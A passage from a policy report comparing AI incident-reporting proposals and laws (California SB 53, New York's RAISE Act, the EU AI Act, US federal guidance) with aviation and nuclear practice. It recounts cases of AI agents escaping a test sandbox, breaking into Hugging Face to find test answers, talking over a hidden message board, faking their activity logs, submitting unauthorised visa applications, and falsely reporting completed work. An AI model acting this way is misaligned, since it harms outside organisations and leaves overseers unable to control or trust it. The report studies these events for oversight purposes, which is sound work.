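4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these have counterparts in aviation and nuclear power. The third resembles the NTSB's work, the fifth a flight recorder, the sixth the FAA's treatment of pilots, and the seventh INPO's follow-up inspections.

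The fourth responds to the difficulty of identifying the AI agents behind an incident. Airlines seldom have this problem because an airliner has a registration number painted on its side. Hugging Face announced its breach before anyone had publicly identified the agents responsible. Without better tracing, a victim might know that an agent had attacked it but not which company to ask for the logs.

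The second recommendation closes the gap in Ortega's plan. It also suits the AI industry, because a model can do damage before it goes on sale. Unlike an aircraft still in the factory, which poses no risk to passengers, a model in a test environment may be able to reach the internet.

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum favours a narrower legal duty that would exclude most near misses. Its members, who include the four companies missing from SAFE, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups, but companies that belong to only one might not hear about lessons learned in the other.

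Wei and Heim offer a framework for comparing such plans. It sorts reporting systems by seven features: purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. They derived it partly from the nine industries they studied, which include rail, dams and pesticides as well as aviation and nuclear power. The table compares the proposals on the main features.

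| Proposal | Who reports, and to whom | Compulsory? | Events, including near misses | Protection and investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2024 | Public bodies first, to the UK government | Government sets up its own system first | Failures in public services, then wider gaps | Government builds a team to investigate |
| CSET, 2024 | Companies and the public, through government, industry and nonprofit channels | Partly | Listed incidents, with voluntary reports of others | Independent agency investigates significant incidents |
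| Federation of American Scientists, 2024 | Companies and individuals, to a federal hub | No | Failures, accidents, security breaches and other hazards | Reports stay confidential |
| Ortega, 2025 | Frontier developers, to a government agency | Yes | Anything that weakens the safety argument, even without harm | Agency investigates and can order changes |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2026 | Companies, to government and to one another | Only for events that meet set criteria | Near misses mostly through voluntary sharing | Governments need the capacity to respond |
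| SAFE, 2026 | Member organisations, to an industry exchange | Only for members | Agents' security incidents and some near misses | Confidential first report, no safe harbour, analysis by the exchange |
| GovAI, 2026 | Frontier developers, to government | Yes | Incidents and near misses, including in training and testing | Trial safe harbours and independent investigation of serious cases |

### Voluntary learning or compulsory oversight?

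Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that people are more candid with someone who cannot punish them. ASRS supports this view, but a similar programme for railway workers, set up by the Federal Railroad Administration and also run by NASA, has struggled. Wei and Heim recount that a 2022 government review found only 23 of about 800 US railway companies taking part. Some companies have since withdrawn because they thought the programme ineffective.

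Companies decide whether to take part in the railway programme, while any pilot can report to NASA without asking their airline. SAFE is more like the railway programme, so OpenAI's engineers cannot take part if the company stays out.

Wei and Heim have other reasons to doubt that ASRS suits AI. AI developers are reluctant to share details of their models and training data, even though others may need these details to understand an incident. Unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. The FAA also works closely with the industry it regulates. A similar relationship with AI companies could lead a regulator to serve their interests instead of the public's.

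Supporters of compulsory reporting argue that the companies with most to hide will not report incidents voluntarily. Some evidence suggests that a legal duty can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced complaints about identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care knowing they would have to report a breach. This shows a benefit of accountability, but not necessarily that companies learned from one another's reports.

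The same study shows that a loophole can weaken a duty to report. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed the loophole then received 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. Hospitals also failed to report many events that the law required them to report.

The two sides also disagree about timing. Weatherford told Tech.eu that Nvidia wanted to "get in front of this conversation" about new laws. A voluntary scheme can start sooner than a law and help lawmakers learn which events are worth reporting. But companies may use it to argue that a law is unnecessary.

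A voluntary body may work best with a regulator behind it. An Oxford paper on voluntary industry initiatives looks to aviation and nuclear power for lessons about frontier AI. Rees found that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close a plant, a kind of backing that SAFE lacks.

If serious and lesser events were reported through separate channels, no single body would have to do two conflicting jobs. A regulator would receive compulsory notices of the serious events, and a body without the power to punish would collect candid accounts of the lesser ones. US aviation works roughly like this.

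Some events would belong in both channels. If an agent breaks into another company's network, the regulator needs to know at once, but other developers also need a frank explanation of why it happened. The FAA handles this overlap by protecting the report while remaining free to act on other evidence of the event. An AI regulator could likewise act on the compulsory notice and the agent's logs, but not on the engineers' analysis in the learning channel. US patient safety law makes a similar distinction.

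EU aviation law makes incident reporting both compulsory and protected. Under a 2014 regulation, pilots, controllers and mechanics must report listed events. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach if they learned of it only through the report. The protection does not cover deliberate misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and it does not override national criminal law. The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has argued for separating reporting from liability in EU law on AI. GovAI's plan similarly combines compulsory reports with trial safe harbours.

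However, more reporting channels would mean more paperwork. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies already have at least 45 cyber reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. As a remedy, they describe the US Coast Guard's single national centre, which takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency. AI incident reports could also go to a single centre, provided that reporters knew which recipients could punish them.

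### Doubts about the nuclear analogy

Many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are not about incident reporting. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Besides its work on safety, the IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, published the same year, concluded that with early preparation, countries could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level that proved manageable in nuclear arms control.

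Others were more sceptical. Ian Stewart, a specialist in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the IAEA might not be the best model for AI. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, wrote that the nuclear governance model would not work. The physical differences are large. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but someone can copy a trained model onto ordinary storage drives and leave the original intact.

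This is a strong objection to treating AI models like uranium, but a weaker one to copying the NRC's reporting rules, because a plant can report that its emergency generator failed without weighing anything. Power station safety is the more relevant comparison for reporting. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on nuclear plant safety, argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments could regulate AI like nuclear energy.

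Ortega justifies this comparison mainly by the number of people who might die. He cites a 1975 study for the NRC that put the worst reactor accident at about 3,000 early deaths, and argues that AI could soon help cause disasters at least that large, for example through biological weapons. He acknowledges that the public models of March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger. Even if he is right about the future, equally deadly technologies can need different reporting rules. Nuclear reporting works partly because engineers know many of the paths to a meltdown and can recognise a step along one. The number of possible deaths does not show whether AI developers can recognise steps toward an AI disaster.

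People can reject the nuclear analogy and still support incident reporting. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and oppose trying to stop its spread the way governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They still want governments to gather evidence about how AI fails.

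## What must AI developers report today?

Companies that train the most capable AI models must report certain serious incidents to California and the European Union, and from January 2027 to New York as well. Most of these duties apply only after an AI system has caused harm. US federal agencies also ask developers to report near misses, but their guidance is voluntary. A White House task force has told developers they must disclose incidents, but no federal law requires them to.

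### California's four triggers

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs cross. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), these developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
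2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

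The first three triggers all require harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft under this law. Only the fourth trigger can cover a near miss, and only if the near miss involves deception.

Suppose an agent doing routine programming work at an AI company gives itself extra permissions, then falsifies its activity log to hide this from staff. It has deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and nobody was testing it for deception. The company must still decide whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of a disaster that could kill more than 50 people. Honest engineers might disagree about that, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

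The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The 15-day report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A nuclear plant's written report must also explain the cause and what the company will do to prevent a repeat.

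Californians cannot use the state's public records law to obtain these reports. The office or the state's Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The office must summarise the incidents each year without naming anyone. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

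A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million the year before. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. The law also has no equivalent of the FAA's promise to pilots, so the Attorney General may use a report against the company that sent it.

The state has two other ways to learn about risks. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may warn the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, and their employer may not retaliate.

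### New York will give developers less time

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered some events that harmed nobody, such as the theft of a model's weights, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law largely adopts California's definition of a reportable incident, so it will produce few reports of near misses.

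Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Europe's two duties to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

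Both articles rely on the same definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much broader than California's. A single death can qualify even if the model contributed only indirectly, and so can unlawful discrimination that injures nobody. But the Act requires the harm or breach to have occurred, so it does not cover near misses.

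"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds deadlines. Companies can sign the code as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. A signatory's deadline for its first report depends on what happened:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
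| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights or the model copying them out by itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. US nuclear plants follow a similar sequence.

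The code's five-day category goes beyond the Act's list because it covers serious breaches even if they injure nobody. OpenAI notified EU authorities about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to GovAI, while California officials said the attack fell below their state's threshold. The code does not require separate reports of near misses. A company should mention them only when they are part of a pattern connected with a serious incident.

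The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than in either American state. Officials who receive the reports must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

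Article 73 sets deadlines of 15 days for most serious incidents, ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Companies report to the authority that supervises products in the country where the incident happened, and each member state sets its own penalties. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. The postponement did not affect Article 55.

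### What the federal agencies ask for

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 covers much more than the state laws, but it is voluntary. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term.

In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit limits that the operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

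An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the agent sends the money to a stranger. If the agent did this by itself, it may be a control incident. If a criminal had hidden instructions in the invoice, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and would not consider it the primary cause of a control incident. The company would still have a security problem.

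A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, engineers might discover that a faulty filter had left a test environment open to the internet overnight, although the agent inside never tried to connect. California's law would not require them to report this, but the federal agencies would like to know about it.

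The first seven of the ten practices cover preventing, detecting, stopping and recovering from incidents. National Law Review highlights several measures that would also make reports more useful. Companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, including records of actions that their controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and the company should cross-check them using AI models from a different family than the one involved. Before restarting an agent, staff should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

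The last three practices deal with reporting:

- **Affected parties:** The company notifies anyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were only a step on the way to another target. It shares timelines and transcripts with the people responding.
- **Government:** The company first meets any legal duty to report. It then voluntarily tells NIST's AI centre and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why.
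- **The public:** The company shares details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", in the words of The Vanguard USA.

Parts of this system are unfinished. The agencies advise each company to set its own incident criteria and severity scores, and leave work on severity scores for later. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people, lists sharing information about incidents as an area for future work.

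The NIST centre that would receive the reports gets only $10 million a year and has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House has threatened AI companies over their incidents, so a developer might reasonably wonder whether the centre is as independent of it as NASA is of the FAA.

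Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in National Law Review, expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If she is right, a company that ignored them might have to explain why in court.

Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if it decides that the document's reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, and one that does so violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standards. The three agencies' guidance might not qualify, because it lets companies set so many of the criteria themselves.

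### The White House says reporting is a duty

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

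The Force had its first case within a week, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The Force responded that reporting and remedying such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But its statement did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what the penalties for noncompliance would be, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story. The Force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

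This statement has no legal force by itself. A presidential task force can impose a duty on private companies only if a law gives that power to it or to an agency it works through, and the Force did not cite such a law. A developer that ignored the statement might still break a state or European law, or a term in a government contract.

Clayton's later comments fit this reading. On 17 October he said the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, MeriTalk reported. The Force would have much less to consider if developers already had a legal duty to report. It has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

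The statement may still influence companies. The FTC can sue businesses for unfair or deceptive practices, and the Pentagon is a large AI customer. A developer might disclose an incident to stay on good terms with both.

### Still waiting for a federal process

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Hoefer reported that it put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. On 12 November, Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for these reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

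At the same meeting, Force officials urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this account to an unnamed official whom Bloomberg interviewed. CNA describes a similar discussion about protecting critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and energy suppliers, so it is unclear which companies would benefit.

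The idea resembles the FAA's waiver for pilots, but the agencies could relax only their own enforcement. They could not by themselves stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing. Pilots also know the conditions of their waiver before they file a report, while the Force had only asked agencies to adopt limits.

Officials met again on 3 December with the companies that signed the accord. Under the resulting timetable, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have until the end of December to hire outside auditors and until the end of January to adopt minimum standards for internal controls. The timetable includes no date for Michael's reporting process.

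Congress has not filled the gap. One Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. That could cover several frontier developers, but only because they sell to the military. CISA's delayed rule on cyber attacks would not fill the gap either, because it would mainly collect reports from the victims of attacks, while the control incidents in the October guidance begin with a company's own agent. The rule's final terms were still unknown in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*.

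### Licensed limits and judgements about harm

The table compares the AI rules with those for American nuclear plants.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses? | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Listed events, including emergencies, some shutdowns and breaches of licence limits | 1, 4 or 8 hours by phone, 60 days in writing | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes, many | Enforcement by the regulator |
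| California SB 53 | Three kinds of harmful event and one kind of deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if urgent | Only some deception | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Few | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
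| EU Article 55 and code of practice | Serious harm or rights breaches and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Only as part of a related pattern | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Article 73, in effect postponed | Serious harm or rights breaches involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authority | No | Set by each member state |
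| US federal practices | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | NIST and the NSA | Yes | None |

The nuclear deadlines are much shorter, but the difference in triggers is more important. Many nuclear triggers refer to limits already written into the plant's licence, such as how long the reactor may run with a broken backup generator, so a plant may have to report even if nobody is hurt.

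Most triggers for reporting AI incidents require harm to have occurred, and the developer must then establish that its model was involved. California's fourth trigger does not require harm, but it does require a judgement about catastrophic risk. Nuclear analysts can estimate how much a broken generator adds to the chance of core damage, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how much a falsified log adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

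California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a little like a nuclear licence. The framework must describe how they set risk thresholds and what they do about the risks, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million if they fail to follow it. But a breach of the framework counts as a critical safety incident only if it also meets one of the four triggers. Legislators could bring the law closer to the nuclear model by requiring developers to report any serious breach.

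The federal definition of a control incident comes closest to a licence limit, because it compares what an agent did with limits that already existed. However, the developer sets those limits without a regulator's approval and may not have written them all down. Staff must also decide whether a breach was "significant". A developer that sets strict, detailed limits for its agents will find more breaches to report than one that sets few, so the government would punish the more careful developer if it judged companies by how many incidents they reported.

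## What counts as an incident when an AI system misbehaves?

Pilots and reactor crews work within limits set in advance. But nobody has written a full list of what a general-purpose AI model may and may not do, so people often disagree about whether its misbehaviour was an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the attack fell below the state's legal threshold for reporting, but OpenAI notified the European Union.

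### Limits that exist in advance

A pilot who should be at 10,000 feet and drifts up to 10,500 has made an error, whether or not another aircraft is nearby. Controllers normally keep airliners at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or several miles apart horizontally, so radar can show that two came too close even if neither crew noticed. A nuclear plant's crew can look up how long their licence lets them run the reactor with a broken generator. These limits settle most cases quickly, but they do not catch everything. At Davis-Besse, staff changed clogged filters every other day without breaking any limit in the licence.

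A general-purpose model has no equivalent. People ask it to do almost anything, usually in a few sentences, and leave most of the limits unstated. For example, someone who asks an agent to get a refund from an airline probably won't add that it must not invent a death in the family. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long guidelines on how their models should behave, but applying them takes a lot of judgement, and reasonable people can apply them differently.

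This makes incidents hard to count. METR had listed 44 cases by August 2026. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed between July and October, but estimated that the total was probably more than 80. About half of the incidents reached someone outside the company.

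The number of incidents also depends on how hard a company looks and what it looks for. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched a much wider range of tests and found nothing as serious. Next it broadened its criteria to include any unintended contact with a real website. These searches found most of the cases it disclosed in October, according to a post quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

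In the three break-ins, Anthropic identified two tendencies that it had already described in milder form in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. One was "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was Claude's tendency to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Unlike a pilot, an AI developer has to decide how far a known tendency must go before it becomes an incident.

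### How a test became an attack

The Hugging Face breach began as an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. To measure this accurately, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, a closed test environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. The models got onto the open internet through that service.

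According to OpenAI's initial account, the agents had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems to look for them. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected the intrusion, shut it down without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. At that point it was not yet clear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents had used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its newest models, and a more capable unreleased model.

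METR later established that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board where they could communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four triggers require harm, in most cases death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The theft of some test answers also caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that would make it a catastrophe under the law.

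The trigger for deception is harder to dismiss. The law excludes deception only in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. Agents that fake their logs have arguably deceived their developer to get around its monitoring. Officials could still decide that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow gave his view before METR published its report in late August, and it is unclear whether he knew about the logs.

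The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have fallen under his stricter earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

According to GovAI, OpenAI notified authorities in Europe. This does not prove that it had to, since companies sometimes report events as a precaution. It is debatable whether the damage to Hugging Face was serious enough to count under the AI Act itself, but the breach fits the code of practice better.

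### Twenty visa applications

The case Anthropic disclosed in October did far less damage. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live government website and submitted it, as Hoefer recounts. The State Department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way. It processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

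An Anthropic AI agent submitted 20 US visa applications, one in May 2026 and the other 19 in August, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025, which is probably a mistake. Anthropic said such events had minimal real-world impact. The White House's Super Intelligence Force called them unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems.

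It is also hard to say whether the model was dishonest. Anthropic raised this problem when describing another case from the same disclosure, in which a model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder through a website. The company concluded that the model had apparently been producing "example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. The website's spam filter caught the tip, but it would have misled a detective who read it.

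### What the rules make of them

The third case in the table below is invented, but it is closer to everyday behaviour than a break-in is. An engineer at an AI company asks a model to check 200 software test results and summarise them. The model accidentally skips 12, notices, and writes that it checked all 200.

| Rules | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Mistake hidden in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
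| California SB 53 (New York's rules will be similar) | No, according to state officials. Nobody was hurt, but the faked logs might count as deception. | No. Nobody was hurt, and no published account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic to avoid its controls. | No. The model misled its developer, but this does not show a higher risk of catastrophe. |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Unclear. It depends on whether the damage counts as serious harm to property. | No. None of the listed harms occurred. | No, unless the skipped results later lead to serious harm. |
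| EU code of practice | Probably. It looks like a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. | No. The State Department's systems were not compromised. | No. There was no security breach. |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | No. The agents were not part of a high-risk system, such as hiring software. | No, for the same reason. | No, unless the model is part of a high-risk system and serious harm follows. |
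| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Yes. The agents left the test and attacked another company, and nobody had told them to. | Probably. The model acted outside its task, but people may disagree about whether this was "significant". | Probably not. It could be a near miss if someone relied on the summary to oversee the model. |

Except for the California officials' view of the breach, these are interpretations of the rules, not official decisions. The federal guidance came out in October, after all the real events.

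The guidance's examples are more helpful than its general definition for classifying the visa applications. Its examples of control incidents include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised payments, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Visa applications and invented tips to the police are both messages to outsiders.

The hidden mistake is harder to classify than an altitude error. Flying 500 feet too high is an error on any flight, but the importance of this mistake depends on what the summary is for. If the 200 results came from a routine software update, the engineer might lose an afternoon. If they came from safety tests on a new model, the same false sentence could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

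### Loss of control or poor containment?

Many newspapers described OpenAI's agents as "going rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, the engineer who has compared AI regulation with nuclear regulation, objected to that phrase and to "loss of human control". She argued that people were mistaking a faulty reward function, a badly designed measure of success, for autonomy. She said the system was doing a task that people had assigned it, with access they had given it. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes, Common Dreams reported.

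Others thought the assigned task made the event more worrying. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said the model had hacked a company because that was the easiest way to do well in an exam, and that "the AI itself was the attacker". Theo Bearman, a former British AI official, called it a "quintessential warning shot". Khlaaf largely agrees with them about what happened, but she emphasises the people who built the test, while they focus on what the model will do when a test has a flaw.

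Khlaaf is right that the breach does not show that the AI had a will of its own. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, removed their usual restraints and left them a way out. Anthropic's three break-ins also fit her account. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet.

But "assigned task" covers only part of what OpenAI's agents did, because nobody had asked them to attack another company. Poor containment does not explain every case either. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not need to escape a sandbox.

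If an airliner leaves its assigned altitude, the crew can report it before anyone knows whether the captain misheard the controller or the altimeter was faulty. Investigators can work out the cause later. AI rules often define incidents partly by their cause, with terms such as "loss of control", "deceptive" and "uninstructed", so a company has to take a position on the cause before it knows whether to report.

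### How the label decides who hears

How a company describes an event also affects where the report goes. A company that calls the Hugging Face breach a cyberattack would contact the police, CISA and the victim. If it calls the breach a control incident, the federal guidance also directs it to NIST and the NSA. In California, reports of a loss of control go to the Office of Emergency Services, but only if someone is hurt. If the company sees only a badly built test, its engineers may fix the test and tell nobody.

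OpenAI said it followed "a traditional security incident response playbook" for the Hugging Face breach, but it had no such playbook when a swarm of its agents used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. After Reuters revealed this in September, OpenAI said the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, concludes that the wiki episode almost certainly involved none of the EU's four kinds of serious harm.

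The wiki episode happened in May, according to Mission Local. Agents exchanging messages on an abandoned website did little harm, but two months later agents exchanged messages while attacking a company. The earlier episode may have been a precursor, and reporting it then could have prompted other developers to check whether their agents were communicating in this way.

At a workshop in May 2026, NIST proposed distinguishing attacks on AI from harm that AI causes, and it is now considering separate guidance for each, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The distinction is sensible, but a victim may not be able to apply it. In July, Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it but not whether a criminal had instructed the agent. If a criminal had, the attack would not be a control incident under the federal guidance. Only OpenAI had the records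 to settle the question, so a victim may depend on the developer to classify the developer's own incident.

Even with complete records, people can disagree about whether an event counts as an incident. In April 2026, according to KQED, a researcher dared an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed test system and send a message. The model did both, then built a route to the wider internet. The researcher apparently had not asked for that route, but a company that preferred not to report it could claim that it followed naturally from the requested escape.

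### Reporting every broken limit

One solution is to make developers report whenever an agent breaks a limit that its operator has set. This approach is the most like a nuclear licence. The federal guidance already advises companies to define each agent's intended scope and security boundary. A company that did this could identify the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications as incidents without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

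The rule would not cover harm that an agent causes while staying within its limits. If a hospital lets a model answer questions about medicines, the model can give a nurse the wrong dose without breaking a security boundary. The federal definition would also exclude cases where an agent follows a criminal's hidden instructions, an omission that the Mitiga executive in TechRadar calls a blind spot.

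However, the rule could produce many trivial reports. An agent that opens a file in the wrong folder has broken a limit, and a large company might record thousands of such events a day. Counting only "significant" events, as the federal definition does, would exclude most of them, but someone would then have to judge which events are significant, and written limits were meant to avoid that judgement.

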